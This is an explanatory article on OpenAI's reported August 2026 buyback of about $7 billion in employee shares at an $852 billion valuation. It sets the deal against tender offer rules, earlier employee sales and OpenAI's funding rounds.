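# OpenAI's $7 billion buyback of employee shares in August 2026

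## OpenAI's purchase of employee shares in August 2026

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is a private San Francisco company. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell theirs only when the company arranges a sale. News came out in August 2026 that OpenAI itself had bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. The price valued the company at $852 billion. Investors had accepted the same valuation in March, when they agreed to invest $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that valuation, $7 billion buys roughly 0.8 percent of OpenAI.

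The deal was both a tender offer and a buyback. A tender offer is an offer to buy shares from their holders, open for a set time and on the same terms to everyone who qualifies. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares with its own money. OpenAI staff had sold shares through earlier tender offers, but to outside investors such as Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, according to *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist.

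### Where the information comes from

Bloomberg first reported the buyback on 10 August, US time, citing two anonymous sources. The date comes from *消息称 OpenAI 依 8520 亿美元估值完成 70 亿美元员工持股回购* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Bloomberg described the deal as already complete, but the day OpenAI paid for the shares is not public.

The fullest retelling, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites two people who describe OpenAI buying the shares itself, without outside investors. Only one person gives the amount, so the $7 billion figure in every headline is less well supported than the identity of the buyer.

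CNBC, the American business news channel, then confirmed the deal. 李's *IPO前再套现*, an article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, relays CNBC's account and credits Bloomberg with first disclosing the size. It doesn't make clear whether CNBC checked that number with its own source or repeated it. CNBC more clearly added details about timing, though the retellings differ. 李 writes that OpenAI was already planning the offer when it closed the March funding round, while 金融界 writes that preparations began after the round closed. Either way, the plan was probably some months old by August. 李's article also misdates OpenAI's previous employee sale, worth $6.6 billion, to October 2024 instead of October 2025, which is a reason to treat small details in these retellings with some care.

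OpenAI had not answered a request for comment from the technology site TechCrunch by the time the site published, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI reportedly completes $7B employee share buyback at $852B valuation*.

Some claims about the purchase are deductions. 赵, also writing for Wallstreetcn, reasons in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* that OpenAI must have used money from its own balance sheet because no outside investor took part, and adds that the March round had left it with plenty. The use of OpenAI's own money is almost certain if Bloomberg's sources were right about the buyer. It is plausible that the March round left OpenAI with plenty of money, but that does not establish which money it spent. Commentators working from the same few facts also drew opposite conclusions about OpenAI's plans for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares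 to the public on a stock exchange. 赵 read the buyback as a clear sign that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO, while Calcalist read it as a possible sign that the company was in no hurry.

### "Nearly" and "about" $7 billion

Accounts of the deal put the amount at "nearly" or "about" $7 billion, but both wordings come from an approximate figure that one person gave Bloomberg. *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that cites Bloomberg, uses "nearly" in its headline and "about" in its opening sentence. "About" is safer because it does not imply that the sum was below $7 billion.

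The difference is small but affects some comparisons. 李 adds the August purchase to two earlier employee sales, of $1.5 billion and $6.6 billion, and puts the total above $15 billion. That is correct only if OpenAI paid more than $6.9 billion in August. Darth Sahara describes the deal as OpenAI's largest internal share transaction, which is a safer claim because it requires only that OpenAI paid more than $6.6 billion.

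### What has not come out

Nobody has reported how many people sold, the limit per person, the price per share or how much stock OpenAI was willing to buy in total. More details were public about earlier sales. When SoftBank bought stock from OpenAI staff at the end of 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 people were eligible to sell at $210 a share and that SoftBank would spend at most $1.6 billion. For the October 2025 sale, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported a limit of $30 million per person.

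OpenAI may have changed the $30 million limit for the August sale. If it kept the limit, at least 230 or so people must have taken part to sell $7 billion of shares. The true number is probably much higher, because many sellers in 2025 did not reach the limit. The Decoder reported that only about 75 people sold the full $30 million that year, so they accounted for about $2.25 billion of the $6.6 billion total, and everyone else sold less.

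The $7 billion total from August is hard to interpret without a figure for how much stock employees offered to sell. In October 2025, OpenAI authorised sales of more than $10 billion, but employees sold only $6.6 billion (Fortune, 2025), so that total reflected how much they wanted to sell at that price, within the rules of the sale. The $7 billion may likewise be all that employees wanted to sell, or it may be the most OpenAI would pay, with some would-be sellers turned away. The two cases would suggest quite different views of the company among its employees.

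### Why employees own shares they cannot sell

OpenAI was a private company in August 2026, so its shares had no market price and the offer could not have carried a premium over one. Private shares get a price only when somebody negotiates it, typically in a funding round or a tender offer, and OpenAI's two latest negotiations produced the same valuation. The company was still private in mid-September, when Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said a listing had slipped to 2027.

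Young technology companies pay staff partly in shares, mainly to save cash and to let employees gain from the company's growth. The usual disadvantage is that employees cannot spend private shares, which becomes a problem when a competitor offers cash. In 2025 Meta was recruiting researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories with pay packages in the nine-figure range. Employees who have already sold some of their shares have less reason to accept such offers, and Fortune presented the October sale partly as a way to help staff turn them down.

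Holders cannot freely sell their shares to a buyer they find themselves. US securities law restricts the resale of shares that a company has not registered for public trading, and private companies commonly add further limits in their agreements with staff, such as requiring the company's consent. 金融界 reported that in the months before the buyback, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acted against unauthorised sales, including sales through special purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to hold an asset. A buyer can acquire a stake in such a vehicle without the OpenAI shares it holds formally changing hands.

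Employees lack liquidity, the ability to turn their shares into cash, even if they are wealthy on paper. Someone with $5 million of OpenAI stock may be unable to raise a deposit on a house with it.

Liquidity is also separate from vesting, the process by which an employee earns shares over time. If a new employee's grant of 4,800 shares vests evenly over four years, a common period in the United States, the employee owns 1,200 shares after one year. Someone who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,800 and forfeits the other 3,000. Employees own their vested shares but still need a buyer for them, and companies can also impose a waiting period before a sale. In the October 2025 sale, employees could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, The Decoder reported. Whether the same rule applied in August 2026 has also not been made public.

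Employees accumulate more vested stock the longer a company stays private. Javier Avalos, chief executive of the private-market data company Caplight, said that OpenAI employees had been fully vested for some time and that companies at this stage feel pressure to give staff a way to sell. 金融界, which carried his remark, cited taxes as part of that pressure. In the United States, employees can owe income tax on stock when they receive it, based on its value that day, even if they can't sell any of it to pay the bill. Stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, create a similar problem because employees need cash to use them and may owe tax as well.

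OpenAI's employee share sales are far larger than is normal for this kind of sale. 金融界, citing The Information, reports that current and former employees of private companies sold about $1.7 billion of stock in 2025. The figure comes from Carta, a company that keeps share records for start-ups. It cannot cover the whole market, since OpenAI staff alone sold $6.6 billion in October 2025, and presumably counts only sales that Carta could see. OpenAI paid its staff about four times Carta's total in August 2026.

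### From profit units to ordinary shares

For most of OpenAI's history, its employees did not own conventional shares. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Unusually, investors and employees could earn only up to a cap, and any profit beyond it would go to the nonprofit. Staff in the for-profit arm received profit participation units. In *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, an article for The Information about an early sale, Victor and Woo described these units as essentially rights to OpenAI's future profits.

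A profit unit is a weaker claim than a share, because it entitled its holder only to profits that OpenAI might one day make, up to the cap, while a shareholder owns a fraction of the company and benefits without limit if its value rises. OpenAI was losing money and had no profits to distribute, so in practice holders got cash for their units by selling them to an investor. Tender offers therefore mattered a great deal to OpenAI staff well before anyone was discussing a stock market listing.

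Press reports from the period use several names for what employees were selling. In 2024, Fortune called them restricted stock units, which are normally promises to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions. In October 2025, it called them "units". Other reports called them "shares". This loose wording hides the fact that the earlier buyers were acquiring something different from what OpenAI repurchased in 2026.

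On 28 October 2025, a few weeks after that year's employee sale, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which issues ordinary stock but whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The change removed the caps on returns and replaced employees' profit units with shares, so the August 2026 purchase appears to be the first tender offer in which OpenAI staff sold ordinary shares. The new structure is also much better suited to a stock exchange listing, because investors there buy shares and would have had trouble valuing a capped claim on distant profits.

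The conversion also means that outsiders cannot work out the missing price per share from the $852 billion valuation without knowing how many shares OpenAI had. In the 2024 sale, a unit sold for $210 at a valuation of $157 billion. The August 2026 valuation was about 5.4 times as high, which would suggest a price of about $1,140 if OpenAI had as many shares in 2026 as it had units in 2024. But one old unit did not necessarily become one new share, and OpenAI had since sold new stock to investors, including in the $122 billion round. Each new share lowers the price that goes with a given valuation.

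## Tender offers: sales to investors and buybacks by the company

In a tender offer, one buyer or a small group of buyers offers to buy shares from many shareholders at once. Each shareholder decides individually whether to tender, which means offering shares for sale on the buyer's terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, says on its page *Tender Offer* that such an offer is typically an "active and widespread solicitation" to buy a substantial percentage of a company's securities.

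That description is not a legal definition, and the federal rules do not contain one. Courts have filled the gap with two tests, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Secondary Sales and Tender Offers* (2024), a law firm's guide. One test, named after the case Wellman v. Dickinson, weighs eight signs of a tender offer:

- The buyer approaches shareholders actively and widely.
- It seeks a substantial percentage of the stock.
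- It offers more than the market price.
- Its terms are firm, not negotiable.
- The purchase depends on holders tendering a fixed number of shares.
- The offer is open only for a limited time.
- Holders come under pressure to sell.
- Public announcements come before or during a rapid build-up of shares.

The other test asks whether holders would probably lack the information they need if the tender offer rules did not apply.

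OpenAI's August purchase matches some of these signs better than others. The company bought from current and former staff at a set valuation, but it bought only about 0.8 percent of its shares, and there was no market price to exceed. Neither difference rules out a tender offer. Stradley Ronon's *Private Company Stock Buybacks and Tender Offers*, another law firm's guide, notes that no single factor or group of factors is decisive, and the SEC applies its basic tender offer rules even to offers that leave the buyer with 5 percent of a company or less.

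### Private sales, funding rounds and open-market buybacks

In a private sale, one holder and one buyer can negotiate the price and take as long as they like, though the company usually has to consent. A private sale becomes harder to distinguish from a tender offer as the number of sellers grows. Mascarenhas reported in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* that SoftBank had bought about $240 million of stock from a small group of current and former OpenAI employees, apparently in spring 2025. Lawyers would look first at the size of the group, even with a sum that large. Because private deals involve no publicity, Gunderson Dettmer treats the number of people approached as the key sign of widespread solicitation.

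In a primary round, by contrast, the company sells new shares and keeps the money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion this way in October 2024, in a round led by Thrive Capital, NBC Boston reported. A year later, OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of existing shares to a group that again included Thrive. 李 dated the employee sale to October 2024, probably because both deals were for the same amount, took place in October and shared a main investor.

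Listed companies can also buy their own shares on the exchange through a broker, paying the market price on the day and often spreading the purchases over months. Sellers do not know that the company is the buyer, and they face no deadline. According to Lexplug's *SEC v. Carter Hawley Hale Stores, Inc*, a federal appeals court held that a company's large open-market purchases of its own stock were not a tender offer, because they did not put shareholders under the kind of pressure that the law was meant to prevent. OpenAI's shares were not listed on an exchange, so an organised offer was the only practical way for it to buy from many people at once.

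### From board approval to payment

The company's board must first authorise the offer. *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a guide for private companies by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes two checks the board must make. If a Delaware company such as OpenAI is buying its own shares, it must pay for them out of surplus, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and the nominal capital behind its shares. This protects creditors, since a company with no surplus would be paying shareholders with money it may owe to others. The board must also find out whether existing investors have a contractual right to block the offer or buy the shares first, and get waivers if they do.

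OpenAI's tender offers have often used the price from its latest funding round. The $210 a share that SoftBank offered in 2024 matched the price in that October's round, and the August 2026 valuation matched the one from March. In 2025, however, a sale of employee stock set a new valuation. Its buyers valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the funding round earlier that year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025).

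The company also decides who may sell and how much. A limit per person stops a few large holders from using up the buyer's money and leaves the wealthiest employees with stock that they can gain from only if the company does well. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI required sellers to have held their stock for two years. Before the 2025 sale, Fortune (2025) instead described the requirement as two years at the company, which would let someone with three years' service sell shares received only a year earlier. Two later accounts describe a holding rule, so that version is probably right.

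Eligible holders then receive a package of documents. No SEC rule for private companies lists what must be in it, but companies have reason to include a lot because they are banned from misleading sellers. According to Gunderson Dettmer, the package usually includes the basis for the price, the risks of selling and of not selling, the tax consequences and the company's financial statements. Companies often hire an agent such as Nasdaq Private Market to put the documents on a secure website, collect forms and pay the sellers.

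Employees must respond by the deadline. If they tender more shares than the buyer wants, the buyer has to scale back, most simply by cutting everyone by the same proportion. For example, if a buyer wants $100 million of stock and holders tender $125 million, it buys 80 percent of the shares each person tendered and returns the rest. An offer may also set a minimum, and the buyer need not purchase anything if holders tender less. Once the offer closes, the buyer must pay promptly for the shares it accepts.

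### The US rules for unlisted companies

Every tender offer must follow the SEC's Regulation 14E, whether or not the company is listed. The buyer must normally keep the offer open for at least 20 business days. If it changes the price or the amount of stock it wants, the offer must stay open for at least 10 business days after it announces the change. The buyer may not buy the same stock outside the offer during it, so it cannot pay a favoured holder more in a separate deal. People who know about an offer before it is public generally may not trade on that knowledge, although they may sell to the buyer making the offer. When an outsider makes the offer, the company must tell holders within 10 business days whether it recommends accepting, recommends refusing or takes no position. The underlying statute also forbids any buyer to mislead holders about important facts.

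The 20-day minimum dates from 1986, according to Simpson Thacher's *New SEC Exemptive Relief for Tender Offers for Equity Securities* (2026). On 16 April 2026, SEC staff halved it for certain offers. The order (SEC, 2026) lets an unlisted company that does not report to the SEC close an offer for its own shares after 10 business days if it pays a fixed price entirely in cash. The company must also tell holders about any change in the price or amount by 9 a.m. Eastern time on the fifth business day before the deadline, and about other important changes by 9 a.m. on the second business day before it. The fixed-price condition rules out Dutch auctions, in which holders state the lowest price they would accept and the buyer uses those prices to set the final one.

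Outside investors did not get the same concession. Ishii, Schnell and Anthony (2026) explain in *7 Key Questions About SEC's Faster Tender Offer Path* that a fund making a tender offer to a private company's employees still has to wait 20 business days. In its *Client Insight*, Gunderson Dettmer expects this to lead more private companies to buy the shares themselves.

The timing makes it doubtful that the SEC order explains OpenAI's switch from investors' money to its own. According to retellings of CNBC's account, preparations began around the close of the March funding round, before the SEC issued the order. The order could have affected the choice of buyer only if OpenAI made that choice afterward. OpenAI may still have used the shorter window the order allowed, but nobody has reported how long the August offer stayed open. In mid-June, Ishii and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed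 deal that had used the shorter window.

A second set of rules, Rule 13e-4, covers a company's offer for its own shares. It applies only to companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC or have to file periodic reports, and to some investment funds (SEC, *Tender offers by issuers*, 2016). OpenAI probably fell into none of these groups in August 2026. 李 reports that the company had confidentially submitted a prospectus in June, but a confidential submission does not by itself require a company to file periodic reports.

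Reporting companies must open a tender offer for their own shares to every holder of that class of stock, pay everyone the highest price that anyone receives, and let holders withdraw shares they have tendered. An unlisted company can exclude its investors, as OpenAI did in 2025, when only current and former employees could sell. OpenAI staff who changed their minds in August 2026 could have withdrawn their shares only if the offer's terms allowed it.

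Reporting companies must also file a public document, Schedule TO, that describes the offer. Much of the uncertainty about the August deal comes from the lack of such a filing. If OpenAI had been listed, anyone could have looked up the price per share, the amount of stock it wanted to buy and the source of the money.

### Who pays and who carries the risk

An employee who sells at a given price receives the same amount before tax whether the buyer is SoftBank or OpenAI, though the tax can differ. The choice matters more to everyone else, because an investor's money goes straight to the sellers and leaves the company's bank balance unchanged, while a buyback uses the company's own cash. Before a buyback, the board has to be sure that the company can afford one.

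The two methods can have the same result if a company is also raising money. Gunderson Dettmer gives the example of an investor who wants 200 shares. The investor can buy 100 new shares from the company and 100 existing shares from employees, or it can buy all 200 from the company, which then uses half the proceeds to buy 100 shares from employees. Either way, the investor owns 200 shares and employees receive half of what it paid. OpenAI's purchase resembles the second version, since it came a few months after the March round. If the March investors knew about the plan, they could have seen part of their money as paying for the employee sale, but whether they knew is not public.

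A sale to an investor leaves the number of outstanding shares unchanged, while a buyback reduces it, whether the company cancels the shares or keeps them to issue again later. Everyone who did not sell then owns a slightly larger percentage of the company. After a buyback of 0.8 percent of the stock, an investor who owned 10 percent would own about 10.08 percent, though the company would have $7 billion less cash. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI cancelled the shares it bought.

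The buyer also takes on the risk that the price will fall. If OpenAI's shares had lost half their value after the October 2025 sale, the investors would have lost $3.3 billion on their purchase, none of it OpenAI's money. If the shares lose half their value after the August 2026 purchase, OpenAI will have paid $7 billion for stock it could later have bought for $3.5 billion. The remaining shareholders, including employees who chose not to sell, will bear that cost. They also benefit if the price rises, because OpenAI will have bought the shares cheaply.

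So far, the risk has paid off for the 2025 buyers. OpenAI's valuation rose 70 percent between their purchase and the March 2026 round, although the price per share rose less because OpenAI issued new stock in the meantime.

A company also knows more about its own prospects than its employees do, so the ban on buyers misleading sellers is especially important in a buyback. An outside investor has less inside knowledge and can refuse to buy if the price looks too high, so its willingness to pay gives employees some independent evidence of what their shares are worth. In OpenAI's August 2026 buyback, that evidence came from the investors who had agreed to the same valuation five months earlier.

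### SoftBank's purchase in 2024

OpenAI had arranged sales of employee shares before SoftBank became a buyer. In February 2024 it completed a sale at a valuation of $86 billion that had been delayed from the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Thrive Capital was to lead that purchase. SoftBank made its offer at the end of 2024.

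Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, gives the fullest account of SoftBank's terms. Each of the roughly 400 eligible people could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. OpenAI told them that $2 billion of stock qualified in total, an average of about $5 million each, so many must have held less than the limit. SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion, so if everyone had tried to sell all their qualifying stock, $400 million of it would have gone unsold.

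Under OpenAI's plan, current employees could sell up to the full $10 million each even if there was such a shortfall, while former employees could count on only $2 million each.

SoftBank probably did not have to turn away any shares. Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) puts the SoftBank deal at $1.5 billion, slightly below the maximum. If that is the amount people sold, SoftBank had room to accept everything. The figure could also be the planned size of the offer, in which case the final amount is unknown. Newsio dates the deal to November 2024, but employees had until 24 December to decide, so November is more likely the month the offer became public.

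SoftBank had reportedly spent $500 million on new shares in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, and it spent about three times as much on this purchase of employee shares. Buying from employees lets an investor build a larger stake without the company issuing new stock and diluting its other shareholders.

### The $6.6 billion sale in October 2025

Five investors bought shares from OpenAI staff in October 2025: Thrive Capital, SoftBank, the investment firm Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the US asset manager T. Rowe Price. OpenAI presented the offer to staff in early September, and news that it had closed came on 2 October, so it can't have been open for much longer than the 20 business days the law then required.

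OpenAI first planned a sale of $6 billion, then raised the ceiling to $10.3 billion, Newsio reports. Employees sold 64 percent of the new maximum. A person briefed on internal discussions said OpenAI saw the low participation as a sign that employees were confident in its future. That is plausible, since employees who expect a higher price have a reason to wait. But a source close to the company would also be likely to present the shortfall favourably, and the holding rule and the limit per person kept some stock out of the sale.

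OpenAI tripled that limit from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked for it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. More than 600 people sold shares. The 75 or so who reached the new limit, about an eighth of the sellers, received $2.25 billion, about a third of the money. The others, at least 525 people, shared $4.35 billion and averaged at most about $8.3 million each.

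Under the old limit, the same 75 people could have sold at most $750 million, $1.5 billion less than they did. If everyone else had sold the same amount, the whole sale would have totaled at most $5.1 billion, short of even the original $6 billion target. Investors wanted more OpenAI stock than most eligible employees were willing to sell, and a small group of large holders supplied much of the difference. Anthropic's staff also sold less than investors had reportedly wanted to buy in that company's sale in early 2026.

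This sale almost certainly valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Bloomberg reported that figure when the sale closed, as did Reuters in a story that RTÉ ran as *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. Some accounts give a different valuation. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026), for example, puts it at around $400 billion.

### Whether August 2026 was the largest

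Darth Sahara's claim that the August 2026 purchase was OpenAI's largest internal share deal is correct by a small margin if deals are measured by the amount sold. "About $7 billion" is roughly 6 percent more than $6.6 billion, so a small error in the August figure could reverse the order.

OpenAI was prepared to let employees sell up to $10.3 billion of shares in 2025, far more than they sold in 2026, though the maximum for August 2026 is unknown. Relative to OpenAI's value at the time of each sale, the August purchase was the smallest of the three main sales since late 2024.

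| Sale | Buyer | Amount sold | Valuation | Amount as share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | about $1.5 billion | $157 billion | 1.0% |
| October 2025 | Five outside investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |

OpenAI's employees received slightly more money in August 2026 than in the 2025 sale but sold a much smaller share of the company. OpenAI would have had to buy about $11 billion of stock to match the 2025 sale as a share of its valuation.

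The table leaves out some smaller deals. Fortune reported that SoftBank had bought $1 billion of employee shares at a $300 billion valuation by August 2025, a total that may include the $240 million purchase from a small group. Mascarenhas put all sales by OpenAI staff from 2021 until about spring 2025 at nearly $3 billion. With the later deals, the total was roughly $17 billion by August 2026, about four-fifths of it from the two largest sales.

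Few private companies have paid out similar amounts. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, held employee sales twice a year for two years, and one of them came to $1.25 billion, according to Caplight figures that Mascarenhas cites. Each of OpenAI's two largest sales was more than five times that size, although SpaceX staff could sell more often. The payments company Stripe came closer. In March 2023 it announced that it had raised more than $6.5 billion to buy shares from current and former employees and to cover taxes on their stock awards. Databricks, which makes data software, said in December 2024 that it would use part of a $10 billion funding round for similar purposes, but did not say how much.

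## What a valuation of $852 billion means

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The price comes from the March 2026 funding round, in which investors agreed to buy about a seventh of the company, and nobody has offered $852 billion for all of it.

It is a post-money valuation, which means that it includes the money investors put in:

**post-money valuation = price per share × all shares, including the new ones**

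Suppose a company has 90 million shares and sells 10 million new ones at $10 each, raising $100 million. It now has 100 million shares, so its post-money valuation is $1 billion. Its pre-money valuation excludes the new shares, so it is $900 million. The difference between the two is always the amount raised.

The $852 billion valuation is the sum of the $730 billion pre-money valuation given in SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* and the $122 billion raised in the round. When OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of the round in late February, Tom's Hardware reported a valuation of $840 billion, including the new money. Other investors added $12 billion over the next month, which raised the valuation to $852 billion without making existing shares more valuable.

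In the invented example, the investors bought only a tenth of the company, but the formula applies their price to the other 90 million shares. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025 was based on a sale of 1.3 percent of the company. A price set by such a small sale would probably fall if all the other holders tried to sell at once.

### Market capitalization, tax appraisals and private quotes

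A listed company's market capitalization is also a share price multiplied by a number of shares, but it uses the latest price on the exchange and usually counts only shares that already exist. Private valuations commonly also count stock options and shares set aside for staff. The bigger difference is that people who think a listed company is overvalued can push its price down, either by selling their shares or by betting against it. In a private round, investors who find the price too high mostly just stay out.

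Private companies that grant stock options in the United States also hire appraisers to value their common stock, normally at least once a year. They do this because employees can face extra tax if their options let them buy stock for less than it was worth on the day of the grant. The appraisal, called a 409A valuation after a section of the tax code, is usually lower than the price investors last paid, partly because employees' stock is hard to sell. OpenAI does not publish its appraisals, but appraisers generally have to consider recent sales, so a $7 billion purchase of staff shares may well have raised the next one.

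Brokers and online marketplaces also quote prices for private shares. A quote may be only one holder's asking price, and actual trades are often small. Some are for stakes in special purpose vehicles, whose managers may charge fees, so the price of a stake can differ from the price of the underlying shares. These quotes are an especially poor guide to OpenAI's value because the company was acting against unauthorised sales in the months before the buyback, and buyers could not be sure it would recognise their purchases. OpenAI's talks with investors in September 2026 are better evidence of what outsiders would pay.

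### Preferred and common stock

Investors in the March round and OpenAI's employees probably own different classes of stock. SoftBank bought preferred shares, which will automatically convert to common shares if OpenAI goes public. Employees almost certainly hold common stock, as is normal at US start-ups, though accounts of the August buyback do not specify the class.

Preferred stock usually gives investors some protection if the company does badly. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, which covers the 2025 round, describes preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference". If the company is sold or wound up, the holder can take back the full amount it invested before common shareholders receive anything, or convert to common stock and take a proportional share of the proceeds if that would pay more.

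Suppose the March investors have the same right and have paid in all $122 billion, and a buyer then acquires OpenAI for $600 billion. Their seventh of the price would be only about $86 billion, so they would take back their $122 billion instead, leaving $478 billion for everyone else. (Investors from the 2025 round paid far less per share and would get more by converting to common shares.) Common shareholders would get about 65 cents for each dollar their shares were worth at the March price, compared with 70 cents if all shares had equal rights.

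The gap would be wider if the company sold for less, and would disappear if it sold for more than $852 billion. It would also disappear if the company went public, because the preferred shares would become common. The two classes should therefore be fairly close in value at a company that investors expect to go public within a year or two.

If OpenAI paid its staff the full March price, it paid as much for common stock as investors had paid for better-protected shares, which an appraiser would consider somewhat generous. The price per share is not public, so a small discount for common stock is possible, but nothing in the reports of an $852 billion valuation suggests one.

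### The money investors committed in March

OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that the round had closed. It put the total raised at $122 billion of "committed capital" and its own value, including that money, at $852 billion. Committed capital is money that investors have agreed to provide but may pay later, in instalments, or only if certain conditions are met.

Three companies accounted for $110 billion of the total. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion each, Bloomberg reported. The remaining $12 billion came from many other investors, including individuals who invested more than $3 billion through banks. All five investors that bought shares from OpenAI staff in October 2025 also took part.

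OpenAI and Amazon said in a joint statement in February that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". OpenAI's March announcement did not mention any conditions.

Amazon described those conditions in an SEC filing, which Equibles reproduces. Amazon must buy the remaining shares once OpenAI meets specified milestones or lists in the United States, whichever happens first. The commitment ends if Amazon has not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028. GeekWire examined Amazon's filings and found that the company had redacted the definition of the milestone. GeekWire also found that, for a listing, Amazon must pay within four weeks of OpenAI giving notice of its plans or within five business days of OpenAI publishing its S-1, the registration document for an IPO, whichever is later.

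OpenAI had submitted its prospectus only confidentially by August 2026, so the listing condition could not yet have required Amazon to pay. OpenAI could have met the secret milestone by then, but no one has reported that it did.

SoftBank scheduled its $30 billion investment as three payments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, none of which depended on a milestone. It borrowed the money for the July payment, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and still planned to make the last payment in October. OpenAI's August buyback therefore took place before SoftBank had finished paying for its shares.

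Amazon's $35 billion and SoftBank's last $10 billion together make up 37 percent of the round. If neither had arrived by August, OpenAI had received at most $77 billion of the round, and less if Nvidia or other investors were also paying in stages.

The delay also affects the valuation, because the $852 billion includes $45 billion of shares that investors had promised to buy but did not yet own. Without those shares, the same price per share gives a valuation of about $807 billion, and the buyback is nearly 0.9 percent of the company instead of 0.8 percent.

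Some of the largest investors had commercial reasons to accept a high price. As part of the February deal, OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips OpenAI runs on. An investor that expects large orders in return can afford to pay more for shares than one that doesn't, so the March price is weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than the $122 billion raised might suggest. But firms with no chips or data centers to sell, such as Sequoia Capital and the Singaporean state investor Temasek, also joined the round.

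### From $157 billion to $1.25 trillion

OpenAI's valuation rose about eightfold between October 2024 and November 2026. The 2024 figure comes from Fortune (2024), and the March 2025 figure comes from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The $500 billion valuation in between came from the employee sale.

| Date | Deal | Valuation before new money | Valuation with new money |
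|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion primary round | about $150 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | $40 billion primary round | $260 billion | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion employee sale | $500 billion | no new money |
| March 2026 | $122 billion primary round | $730 billion | $852 billion |
| August 2026 | about $7 billion buyback | $852 billion | no new money |
| November 2026 | primary round of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | up to $1.27 trillion |

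OpenAI's headline valuations include the cash that new investors put in, so comparing them exaggerates how much existing shareholders gained. It is better to compare the valuation after one deal with the valuation before new money in the next. By this measure, the valuation rose 46 percent from October 2025 to March 2026, to $730 billion, while the headline figure rose 70 percent. From October 2024 to March 2025, it rose about 66 percent, while the headline figure nearly doubled. These are still estimates of shareholders' gains, because OpenAI also issued stock to employees and reorganised its ownership in October 2025.

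The latest increase needs no such adjustment, because the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money while the $852 billion one includes it (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The two valuations imply that the price per share rose by up to 47 percent. This made Amazon's unpaid $35 billion commitment more attractive. Amazon would pay the March price per share, so it would get stock worth roughly $50 billion at the November price.

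OpenAI's sales grew quickly too. Fortune put monthly revenue at $300 million in August 2024, an annual pace of $3.6 billion, so the valuation that October was about 44 times annual sales. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, which makes the $852 billion valuation about 36 times annual sales. By the end of September, annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The November valuation of $1.25 trillion was 25 times that revenue.

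On these numbers, investors paid less for each dollar of OpenAI's sales even as the total valuation rose sharply. But annualized figures can mislead because they assume that a short period's revenue will continue for a year. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that in September, OpenAI gave investors a figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month earlier.

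### The November 2026 round

Talks about a new private round became public in September, after Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported early discussions at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

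OpenAI then sought to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the valuation, and by 22 October the company had cut it to $1.25 trillion. It still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, with the US investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round. It wanted signatures by the end of the following week.

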